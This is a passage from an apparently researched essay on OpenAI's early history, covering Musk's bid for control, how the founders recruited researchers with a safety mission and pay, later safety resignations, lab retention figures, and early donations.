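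Musk also had contacts that an ordinary startup would lack. He testified that he was the only person at OpenAI whose calls Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would answer. Brockman conceded that he could not have called Nadella himself, but said Altman had also worked to obtain computing power. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if it would "evangelize" Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the draft terms made him nauseous. Microsoft dropped the condition, and Musk told an aide that it would be worth "way more than $50M" not to look like Microsoft's marketing department.

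### Fear of AI and fear of Google

The founders of OpenAI feared that nobody would be able to control advanced AI, and also that the wrong person would control it. They wrote more about the second fear in their emails to one another.

On launch day Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" by organizations they knew well, but had "right on our side". In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was afraid that DeepMind might succeed, and did not suggest that its engineers were sloppy or that its AI would malfunction. Two months later The New York Times asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called fears of AI "hysterical". Musk drafted a reply that recommended caution and said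 that no single company or person should control AI, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI".

In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, this attitude counts as high enmity, which makes teams take more risks. A founder who mainly fears Google also has a reason to hurry, while fear of an uncontrollable machine would be a reason to go slowly.

OpenAI's plan to share its research shows how the two fears could conflict. When OpenAI launched, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" might misuse that research. Altman answered that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, just as most people being good protects society from criminals, and that a single, vastly more powerful AI would be much worse. Musk said that they had debated the question "quite a bit".

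Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which the Future of Life Institute republished, objected that this answer assumes AI will improve slowly and be easy to control. In that case, who owns AI matters most, and sharing it is sensible. But if AI became superintelligent very quickly, in the "hard takeoff" that Bostrom feared, no equally capable AIs would exist to restrain it. The essay also complained that everyone in Levy's interview kept talking about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it would certainly do what its user wanted.

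Someone sent Musk the essay on January 2, 2016, and he forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever granted that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that "open" in the lab's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup".

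OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in its first reply to Musk's lawsuit to show that he had never expected the lab to give AGI away. The emails do show this, and they also show that the founders took the danger of an uncontrolled AI seriously enough to plan to abandon openness, their main safeguard against one company having too much power. If OpenAI stopped sharing its work, the public would have to trust whoever ran it, and the founders had not settled who that would be.

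### The fight for control

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether it should remain a nonprofit. They had concluded that building AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power, far more than they expected to raise in donations. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting on July 13, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", he wrote, and called this perhaps "another reason to change course". After an OpenAI program beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 on August 11, Musk told the others that it was time for the next step.

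In a longer account that December, OpenAI (2024) reproduced many of the messages that followed. Musk wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit company and hold 50% to 60% of its shares. He would appoint four directors, and his co-founders would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that "this will change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

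Brockman and Sutskever were willing to give Musk control for two or three years. According to Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between the two sides, their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would ever have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

In an email on September 20, they warned that Musk could end up with the "AGI dictatorship" he feared from Hassabis. They doubted his promise to give up control because he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. He had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they thought they would lose this power once the company was close to AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual. They also criticized themselves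 for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for neglecting the question of control because they did not seriously imagine succeeding.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

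In court in 2026, the two sides gave these accounts of the dispute:

| Question | Musk's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted a for-profit company? | He accepted one that would serve the nonprofit. His co-founders wanted to own as much as possible. | Everyone did, and Musk had one registered. |
| Why did Musk ask for a majority? | He was the largest donor, and his control would have been temporary. | He wanted total control and refused to sign a contract limiting it. |
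| Why did he withhold money? | He would not fund other people's startup. | He did it in the middle of the negotiations, leaving Reid Hoffman to cover salaries. |
| Why did he leave? | He had lost confidence in the others and thought OpenAI could not compete with Google. | He could have neither full control nor a merger with Tesla. |

Altman testified that Musk had at first suggested taking 90% of the shares, DW reported. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his testimony that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. Emails from 2017 confirm that Musk wanted a majority and initial control. The evidence for the 90% figure and the remark about his children is mainly Altman's testimony, given nine years later while he was defending himself against a lawsuit.

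Musk's suspicion of his co-founders also has some support. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes his testimony that he found them "somewhat disingenuous" about why they wanted a for-profit company. His lawyers showed the jury Brockman's private journal from August 2017, which described the negotiations as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and noted that the change could bring Brockman $1 billion. Brockman testified that he wanted fair compensation and had never promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. He may have both objected to an AGI dictatorship and wanted the billion dollars. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle which side was right about 2017.

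### Tesla and Musk's exit

On January 31, 2018, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Tesla, suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", help it develop self-driving cars, and use the revenue to pay for research. Musk forwarded the suggestion to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". By OpenAI's account, the lab would immediately have had a $1 billion budget.

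Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders differed from OpenAI's mission. Brockman gave further objections at the trial. He said Musk had told him the work would have to be secret because Tesla's shareholders would not like it, and that he had feared Tesla's driver-assistance system would absorb the AGI project.

Brockman's reply to Musk was about reputation. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", he wrote. To keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, give policymakers unbiased advice, and put increasing effort into the safety problem, in contrast to the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he added. Brockman presented safety work as both a competitive advantage and necessary for everyone's survival, and he seems to have seen no tension between the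 two. His email was private, which makes it better evidence of his beliefs than a press release, but he was writing to a donor who cared about safety and whom he wanted to keep.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. OpenAI dates his farewell meeting with the staff to February 20, while KTVU's report of Brockman's testimony gives February 18. According to Brockman, Musk said that he saw no hope for OpenAI, that he would pursue AGI at Tesla, and that he would not work on safety there because catching up was more important. Brockman recalled him saying that there was no point if "the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". In this account, Musk still argued for entering the race, but no longer on the grounds that he would be more careful than his competitors.

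Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher in the audience, told Musk that racing toward AGI sounded reckless. Achiam testified that Musk snapped and called him a jackass. At a later meeting Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam and Brockman, who both testified, had a financial interest in the trial, since Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion. But the trophy would be a strange thing to invent, and it suggests that some staff saw safety as a cause they would defend against OpenAI's co-chair.

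Altman testified that Musk's departure raised the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). According to Bloomberg, he also testified that people worried about how OpenAI would raise money without Musk, what Musk's competing project would do, and whether he would "take a vengeance on us or something". Musk continued to pay rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, but in December 2018 he told his former co-founders that without a dramatic change they had no chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google. He wrote that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately and that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis".

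## Recruiting researchers with a mission

OpenAI needed a few dozen researchers before it needed billions of dollars a year. Many of them could earn more elsewhere, and as a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares of its own to give them. Its founders could offer a cause, and their emails from late 2015 and early 2016 show how much they relied on it and how much money they offered as well.

### The announcement as a job advertisement

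On November 22, 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the blog post that would introduce OpenAI. He thought it mainly had to appeal to "the research community (or at least the subset we want to hire)". He hoped to present OpenAI as a neutral group that cared about "humanity winning", which he called the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted one version for the general public, who might then root for OpenAI, and a longer one for recruits. He also told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. By OpenAI's count in 2024, the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

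On December 8 Musk was still rewriting the opening paragraphs. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", he told Altman, adding that he was not sure Brockman understood this. His draft described a nonprofit that would benefit "humanity as a whole". It ended by telling researchers directly that the outcome was uncertain and "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but that he hoped the goal and the structure would matter most to "the best in the field". Altman rewrote the middle and kept this ending unchanged.

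Neither version of the opening mentions that AI might kill people, although both men had said so in public. The only danger described is that a few people might control the technology. Many researchers found talk of extinction embarrassing, so leaving it out probably helped with recruiting.

Advertising low pay can help a lab recruit committed researchers, because candidates who apply anyway are more likely to believe in the work and can expect their colleagues to believe in it too. But the founders seem to have become wary of doing so. In the version OpenAI published on December 11, a remark that "the work is difficult" replaced the line about low pay.

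That morning Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering" his recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought they were "all motivated by the mission here", but said a raise would show them that OpenAI meant to take care of them. About an hour later he reported that everyone felt great and was saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

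This is weaker evidence of the mission's influence on recruits than it looks. Altman was paraphrasing them to his most important donor, before any of them had seen the offers he expected from DeepMind, and the recruits also got their raise.

### What the recruits gave up

Brockman described OpenAI's pay in an email to Musk on February 21, 2016. OpenAI had offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 and asked each for "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers". They also received 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. Newer recruits got $175,000 plus an annual bonus of $125,000 in cash or stock, which could fall to nothing if they performed badly.

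The stock is hard to value. Brockman put 0.12% of Y Combinator at $125,000, after discounting it 20% for each of the eight years before anyone could sell it. At that price, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000. He did not say how many years they had to work for it. If OpenAI spread the stock over four years, as startups commonly do, a founding member earned about $340,000 a year. If it gave them the full 0.25% every year, they earned about $535,000 a year.

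Brockman also listed what several researchers earned or could earn elsewhere. He planned to give Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, the same terms as the founding team.

| Researcher | Annual pay elsewhere | OpenAI's offer, with stock or bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000, offered by DeepMind | $340,000–535,000 | $90,000–285,000 more |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, at Google | $340,000–535,000 | $230,000–425,000 less |
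| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, at Facebook | $300,000 | $500,000 less |
| Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million, offered by Facebook | $340,000–535,000 | $715,000–910,000 less |

Zaremba seems to have given up between 57% and 73% of his pay for the mission, counting the raise and stock he received from OpenAI. The figure is 86% if OpenAI's original $175,000 is compared with Facebook's $1.25 million, though Facebook had made its offer only verbally. Schulman gave up no pay, at least compared with DeepMind. OpenAI's package was worth more than DeepMind's offer, and more than the $300,000 he thought he could easily have negotiated there.

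On Brockman's assumptions, a $125,000 bonus taken in Y Combinator stock would be worth about $750,000 after eight years, which he said "sounds a lot more impressive". The founding team could choose SpaceX shares instead, though Brockman did not know whether anyone had. SpaceX has since gone public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026).

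Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the size of the pay cut. Brockman asked Musk whether they should tell him to join only if he was excited enough to take it. Musk preferred to raise the offer. He replied "Let's go higher", since without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

The New York Times reported in 2018 that, according to OpenAI's tax filing for 2016, the lab had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million and Goodfellow more than $800,000. Goodfellow had only arrived in March, but his OpenAI pay was still more than Google had been paying him for a full year. Sutskever told the newspaper that he had turned down several times as much elsewhere. The mission does seem to have helped OpenAI hire some very expensive researchers for less, but the discount shrank when the founders wanted someone badly enough.

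### Openness as a way to hire

Researchers also care about publishing because it builds their reputations. This gave OpenAI's founders a second reason to share their research, which came up when they discussed *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that warned against doing so.

On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court exhibit emailed the essay to Musk. The sender had noticed OpenAI's founders giving interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". The sender presumed Musk knew that open sourcing was no "panacea", warned that it might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counterarguments.

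Sutskever replied within an hour of Musk forwarding the email. He conceded that OpenAI should become less open over time, but added in parentheses that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed five minutes later. OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email in the main text of its 2024 reply to Musk's lawsuit, but ended the quotation just before the parentheses.

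The founders told the public that openness would protect against a dangerous concentration of power, while the lab's leading scientist valued it, at least for the time being, as a way to hire. They did not hide that it might end. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft reply to a Wired fact checker that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He did not mention recruitment. The leaders already expected to publish less when researchers who wanted to publish joined the lab that spring.

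Sutskever was probably right that openness attracts researchers. The Financial Times revealed in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some of its papers, and DeepMind's advantage in hiring has shrunk. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks the careers of AI researchers, links the two in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). But DeepMind was also moving staff from open-ended science to products, and its rivals were offering a great deal of money, so nobody can say how much the embargo mattered.

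### Careers in safety

By 2017, people who worried about advanced AI could get career advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where they are expected to do the most good. In July 2017 it released a podcast interview with Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, about why the world needed AI researchers and how to become one. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Amodei saying "We're trying to build up a team" and describing a safety team that consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to start.

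The movement made recruiting much easier for OpenAI by persuading people that AI was dangerous and telling them how to qualify for a job working on the problem. OpenAI could then choose among them. But these recruits had formed their idea of the mission before they met their employer, and they could judge the lab by it.

In 2017 Amodei recruited Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, but Hedley was soon disappointed. He proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO to avoid a dangerous race. According to Alexander, Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and win. This is only Hedley's side of the disagreement. Still, Brockman's question was natural for an executive who thought the mission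 depended on winning, and Hedley evidently understood the mission differently.

### Superalignment

OpenAI made its most ambitious appeal to safety researchers in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and invited people who had succeeded in other areas of machine learning to switch to alignment.

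Computing power is a large part of what a lab can offer a researcher, since experiments on big models cost far more than a university can usually afford. OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power the company already had, spread over four years, and OpenAI was growing quickly. If its supply grew tenfold, for example, the full 20% would amount to only 2% of the new total.

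The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman the previous November, left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the share of computing power it promised the team.

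OpenAI had hired people to solve what it called one of the most important problems of the time, so they would notice if the company treated it as less important. Higher salaries would have done little to satisfy them, because they could not use the money to buy the computers they lacked.

Other staff left OpenAI that spring for similar reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although according to Alexander this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the clause after it became public. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit to warn about AI, while Leike went to Anthropic and said he would continue "the superalignment mission" there. Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI, could recruit people because OpenAI had disappointed them.

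### What the retention figures measure

The figures most often cited as proof of Anthropic's appeal come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers. SignalFire (2025) described the company's 80% retention rate as dominance. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, that rate is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. For every engineer who left Anthropic for OpenAI, about eight went the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

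Zeki's newer figures, compiled in August 2026, show how many researchers and advanced engineers join a lab for each one who leaves. They cover 20,900 people at ten companies.

| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Joiners for each leaver in 2025 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

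Anthropic leads on both measures, but DeepMind is a close second on one and last on the other. DeepMind's ranks differ partly because conditions there have changed. Its ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The measures also count different things, and Zeki's ratio rises when a lab expands, even if its staff become no more loyal.

Suppose two labs each lose 7% of their researchers in a year. If one grows by 152%, Zeki's figure for Anthropic's average annual growth, it hires about 23 people for each one who leaves. If the other grows by 27%, Zeki's figure for DeepMind, it hires only about 5. Growth does not explain all of the difference between labs, however. A lab that grew by 97% a year, as OpenAI has, and lost 7% of its researchers would hire about 15 people for each one who left, well above OpenAI's actual ratio of 5.7. OpenAI does seem to lose a larger share of its researchers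 than Anthropic.

The results also depend heavily on method. Tech Today's *SignalFire*, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives SignalFire's 2025 ratios as about 2.7 for Anthropic, 2.2 for OpenAI and 2.1 for Meta. These are much closer together than the ratios in Zeki's data. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that the startups' small staffs and short histories make their retention hard to assess. SignalFire and Zeki also both rely on incomplete career records.

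Even perfect hiring and retention figures would show only that people preferred the whole job to the alternatives, not whether they chose it out of concern for safety. Anthropic's early employees may have stayed for the mission, but they also held stock in a company worth $61.5 billion by May 2025, and leaving early could mean losing some of it. Anthropic also gives its staff more autonomy, partly to compete with the salaries and prestige of bigger firms, according to Fortune (2025). Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues had left partly for stock in Anthropic and OpenAI before the two companies went public.

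The mission's effect on recruiting is easier to judge when a rival offers more money. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers for a new superintelligence group. Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's technology chief said this figure was total pay, which some new hires had received. At least seven people left OpenAI for Meta. Fortune (2025) reported Amodei's claim that most of the Anthropic employees Meta approached had stayed, even though he refused to match its offers. He thought it would be unfair to negotiate individually because Anthropic paid everyone at a given level by the same rules.

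This is the best evidence that Anthropic's employees cared about something besides pay, though it comes from their employer. Some may have expected Anthropic's stock to be worth more than Meta's offer. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI has since paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees earn their stock sooner.

### Asking candidates about money

As Anthropic became rich, it had to worry about attracting people who did not care about its mission. Fortune (2025) reported that applicants in 2025 had to answer the question "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words without help from AI. Every candidate also goes through a "culture interview". One candidate told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, 2026) that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went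 to zero. Two former employees said this question was new, but posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest Anthropic was already asking it in 2025.

In 2021, when Anthropic's stock was worth little, it would have seemed odd to ask whether recruits were joining for the money. By August 2026 the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and it advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, according to Fore. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), an unnamed source said that Amodei was concerned about new people coming for the money. Online commenters replied that his company paid the most, The Next Web reported. Their point was fair, though a lab that paid much less would struggle to hire anyone its rivals wanted.

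An interview question is a poor way to find out who would put the mission first. Some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and the right answer is easy to guess even without it. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said no and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Brockman's idea of asking Tulloch to take a pay cut was a more reliable test, because saying yes would have cost Tulloch about $500,000 a year.

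The interview may still help inside the company. According to Fortune, Amodei has said he tried to make sure employees believed the company was sincere and that "everyone else there is working for the right reason". Employees who think their colleagues are there for the stock have less reason to accept sacrifices themselves.

### Leaving Anthropic

Until 2026, most researchers who publicly resigned over safety were leaving OpenAI. In February of that year, PC Gamer reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had resigned with a letter that praised the company and warned that "the world is in peril". Researchers also left OpenAI that week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Sharma's letter, which included footnotes and a poem, concerned more than AI, so it was hard to treat as a judgment of Anthropic.

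Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in early September that he was quitting because both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. He was objecting to the argument for entering the race at all, which had helped to recruit many of his colleagues.

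Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it would, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China was helping people justify going ahead.

He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his stock vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. This makes him a more credible witness than someone who leaves after making a fortune. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned stock in OpenAI, but he had criticized OpenAI as well.

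Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, although more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Two senior colleagues then publicly supported parts of the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

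Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned. Marks said companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly for fear of less responsible competitors. Both men evidently shared much of Coxon's assessment of the danger but drew a different conclusion about where to work, so a low resignation rate is not evidence that a lab's employees feel safe. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs.

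Others have kept leaving. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned that autumn and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants. Coxon had urged researchers at the labs to consider whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", almost exactly the reason Altman gave Musk in 2015 for starting a lab.

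## Raising money from donors and investors

A researcher who left Google for a smaller salary at OpenAI was in effect donating money to the lab, but the founders also needed cash for computers. They went first to donors, who could hope for a better future but no financial return. When donors could not give enough, OpenAI turned to investors, and the frontier labs that came after it started with investors. Fear of AI can be enough to persuade a donor, but an investor also wants to hear how the company will make money. Founders often discussed danger in one place and profit in another.

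### The billion-dollar pledge

On November 22, 2015, Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The launch announcement three weeks later listed the funders as Musk, Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Thiel, Y Combinator co-founder Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, the technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit that Altman had set up. According to the announcement, they had committed a total of $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

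*Elon Musk used to say he put 100M in* (2023) compared the pledge with federal tax filings. From its founding through 2021, the nonprofit received $133.2 million, about 13% of the amount announced. YC Research gave nothing. Most of the money arrived before 2019, and donations in 2021 totaled $3,066.

Estimates of Musk's share have varied widely. He used to say he had given about $100 million. The Tribune's *Musk never donated 100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* reports that public filings definitely tied only about $15 million to him, partly because his gifts had passed through another nonprofit. The Musk Foundation gave $10 million in 2016 to YC.org, which gave OpenAI $10 million. YC.org gave another $16 million in 2017, of which at least $5 million was probably Musk's. At the 2026 trial, Musk put his total at $38 million, which is consistent with OpenAI's count. According to *Live updates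 from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*, he testified that he had been giving $5 million a quarter, plus $3 million a year in rent.

Musk also admitted in court that he had said he would commit up to $1 billion. He said he paid less because he had lost faith in OpenAI's mission. According to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, he wanted credit for contributing his reputation and the lab's name. Other donors gave about $95 million, so he would have had to give about $905 million to keep his promise in full, and he gave about 4% of that.

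The pledge still made a new lab look like a serious rival to Google in the week it was hiring, and outsiders could not verify the pledge for years. It was also easy for the donors to make, since none of them had committed to a public payment schedule.

Musk, the donor who was most publicly afraid of AI, does not seem to have attached conditions to his gifts either, such as a requirement to do particular safety work. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on Musk's donations and none could, including his financial adviser and his chief of staff.

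### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and had questioned Tallinn in 2011 about MIRI's results, joined OpenAI's board. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

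According to Open Philanthropy's published reasoning, OpenAI first approached it about funding for safety research, and it responded by proposing a general grant and a partnership. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on the work the money would fund. If OpenAI became one of the labs that built transformative AI, a funder with a board seat could influence how it handled safety and governance. The grant offered no financial return, and Open Philanthropy's argument for it was entirely about the danger of AI.

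Open Philanthropy also disclosed conflicts of interest. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure let readers take these ties into account, but it did not make Karnofsky more independent of the people he was supposed to oversee.

The blogger Benjamin Hoffman criticized the deal within weeks. He pointed out that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI already claimed to have. If OpenAI did not need the money, he reasoned, it must have wanted something else in exchange for the board seat, most likely an endorsement from people who worried about AI safety. Hoffman thought this was a lot to give for a seat, since Open Philanthropy would be using its reputation to support a lab that might make the danger worse.

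Part of that argument now looks wrong, because most of the $1 billion never arrived. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, it provided about 23% of everything the nonprofit received through 2021, so OpenAI did need the money. But Hoffman's worry about the endorsement does not depend on the size of the grant.

People also disagree about what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky left in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic with her brother. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year and in November 2023 voted with three other directors to fire Altman. He returned within five days, and she lost her seat. A defender of the grant can argue that people who cared about safety had a vote when it mattered most. But they failed to keep Altman out, and by then OpenAI had had their support for more than six years. It is hard for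 outsiders to judge what Karnofsky accomplished in private between 2017 and 2021.

### Why gifts ran short

Three months after the grant, Sutskever explained to Musk why computing power had become important. Until recently, he wrote, a large cluster had let a lab run many experiments at once but not a single big one quickly, so an academic lab could compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

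Sutskever put the case more fully on July 12, 2017, in a memo titled "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI published in 2024. He argued that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along but needed faster hardware. Breakthroughs, he wrote, had historically come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose the thread if an experiment takes longer, so a lab's hardware limits what it can discover. He compared computers to particle accelerators, because a physicist can't make up for a machine that is too small by being clever.

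He then listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI":

- the best AI results in the field each year
- an increase from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible
- growth from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020
- an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new chip

The word "safe" appears in the introduction to the list, but none of the four items is about safety.

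The 5,000 processors would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Musk's donations of $5 million a quarter could just about have paid for that. But Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would have to raise its spending exponentially every year, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, already had around 100,000 processors. He had "reason to believe" that OpenAI could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, but $10 billion was 75 times as much as donors ever gave.

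He did not specify a growth rate. If hardware spending had tripled each year from $12 million, OpenAI would have spent $156 million on hardware alone by the end of the third year, more than all the donations it received through 2021.

Some of the memo's forecasts were far too optimistic. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he promised to completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, by the end of August. He also seems to have underestimated the cost. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments alone at $750 billion, although much of that will go toward serving customers. Still, Sutskever was right that costs would rise, and his underestimate made no difference to a nonprofit that could not have paid even the amount he predicted.

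At first, the founders still sought donations. The day after the memo, Musk told Brockman that he was going to ask for donations in Sun Valley, where an investment bank holds an annual gathering of executives. A week later, Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI that began with a nonprofit until the end of 2017, followed by a for-profit company that did both AI research and hardware. The last step was a "government project", with question marks in place of a date.

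Musk suspended his quarterly donations during the fight over control of OpenAI. Altman testified that OpenAI was "kind of running the org on a shoestring". In 2018 it hoped to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, according to *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The major donors included Hoffman's foundation, Good Ventures, Amazon Web Services, Gabe Newell (co-founder of the video game company Valve), and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency trading firm. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes a court filing in which Musk's side acknowledges that the founders worried donations would not be enough.

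### Microsoft's billion

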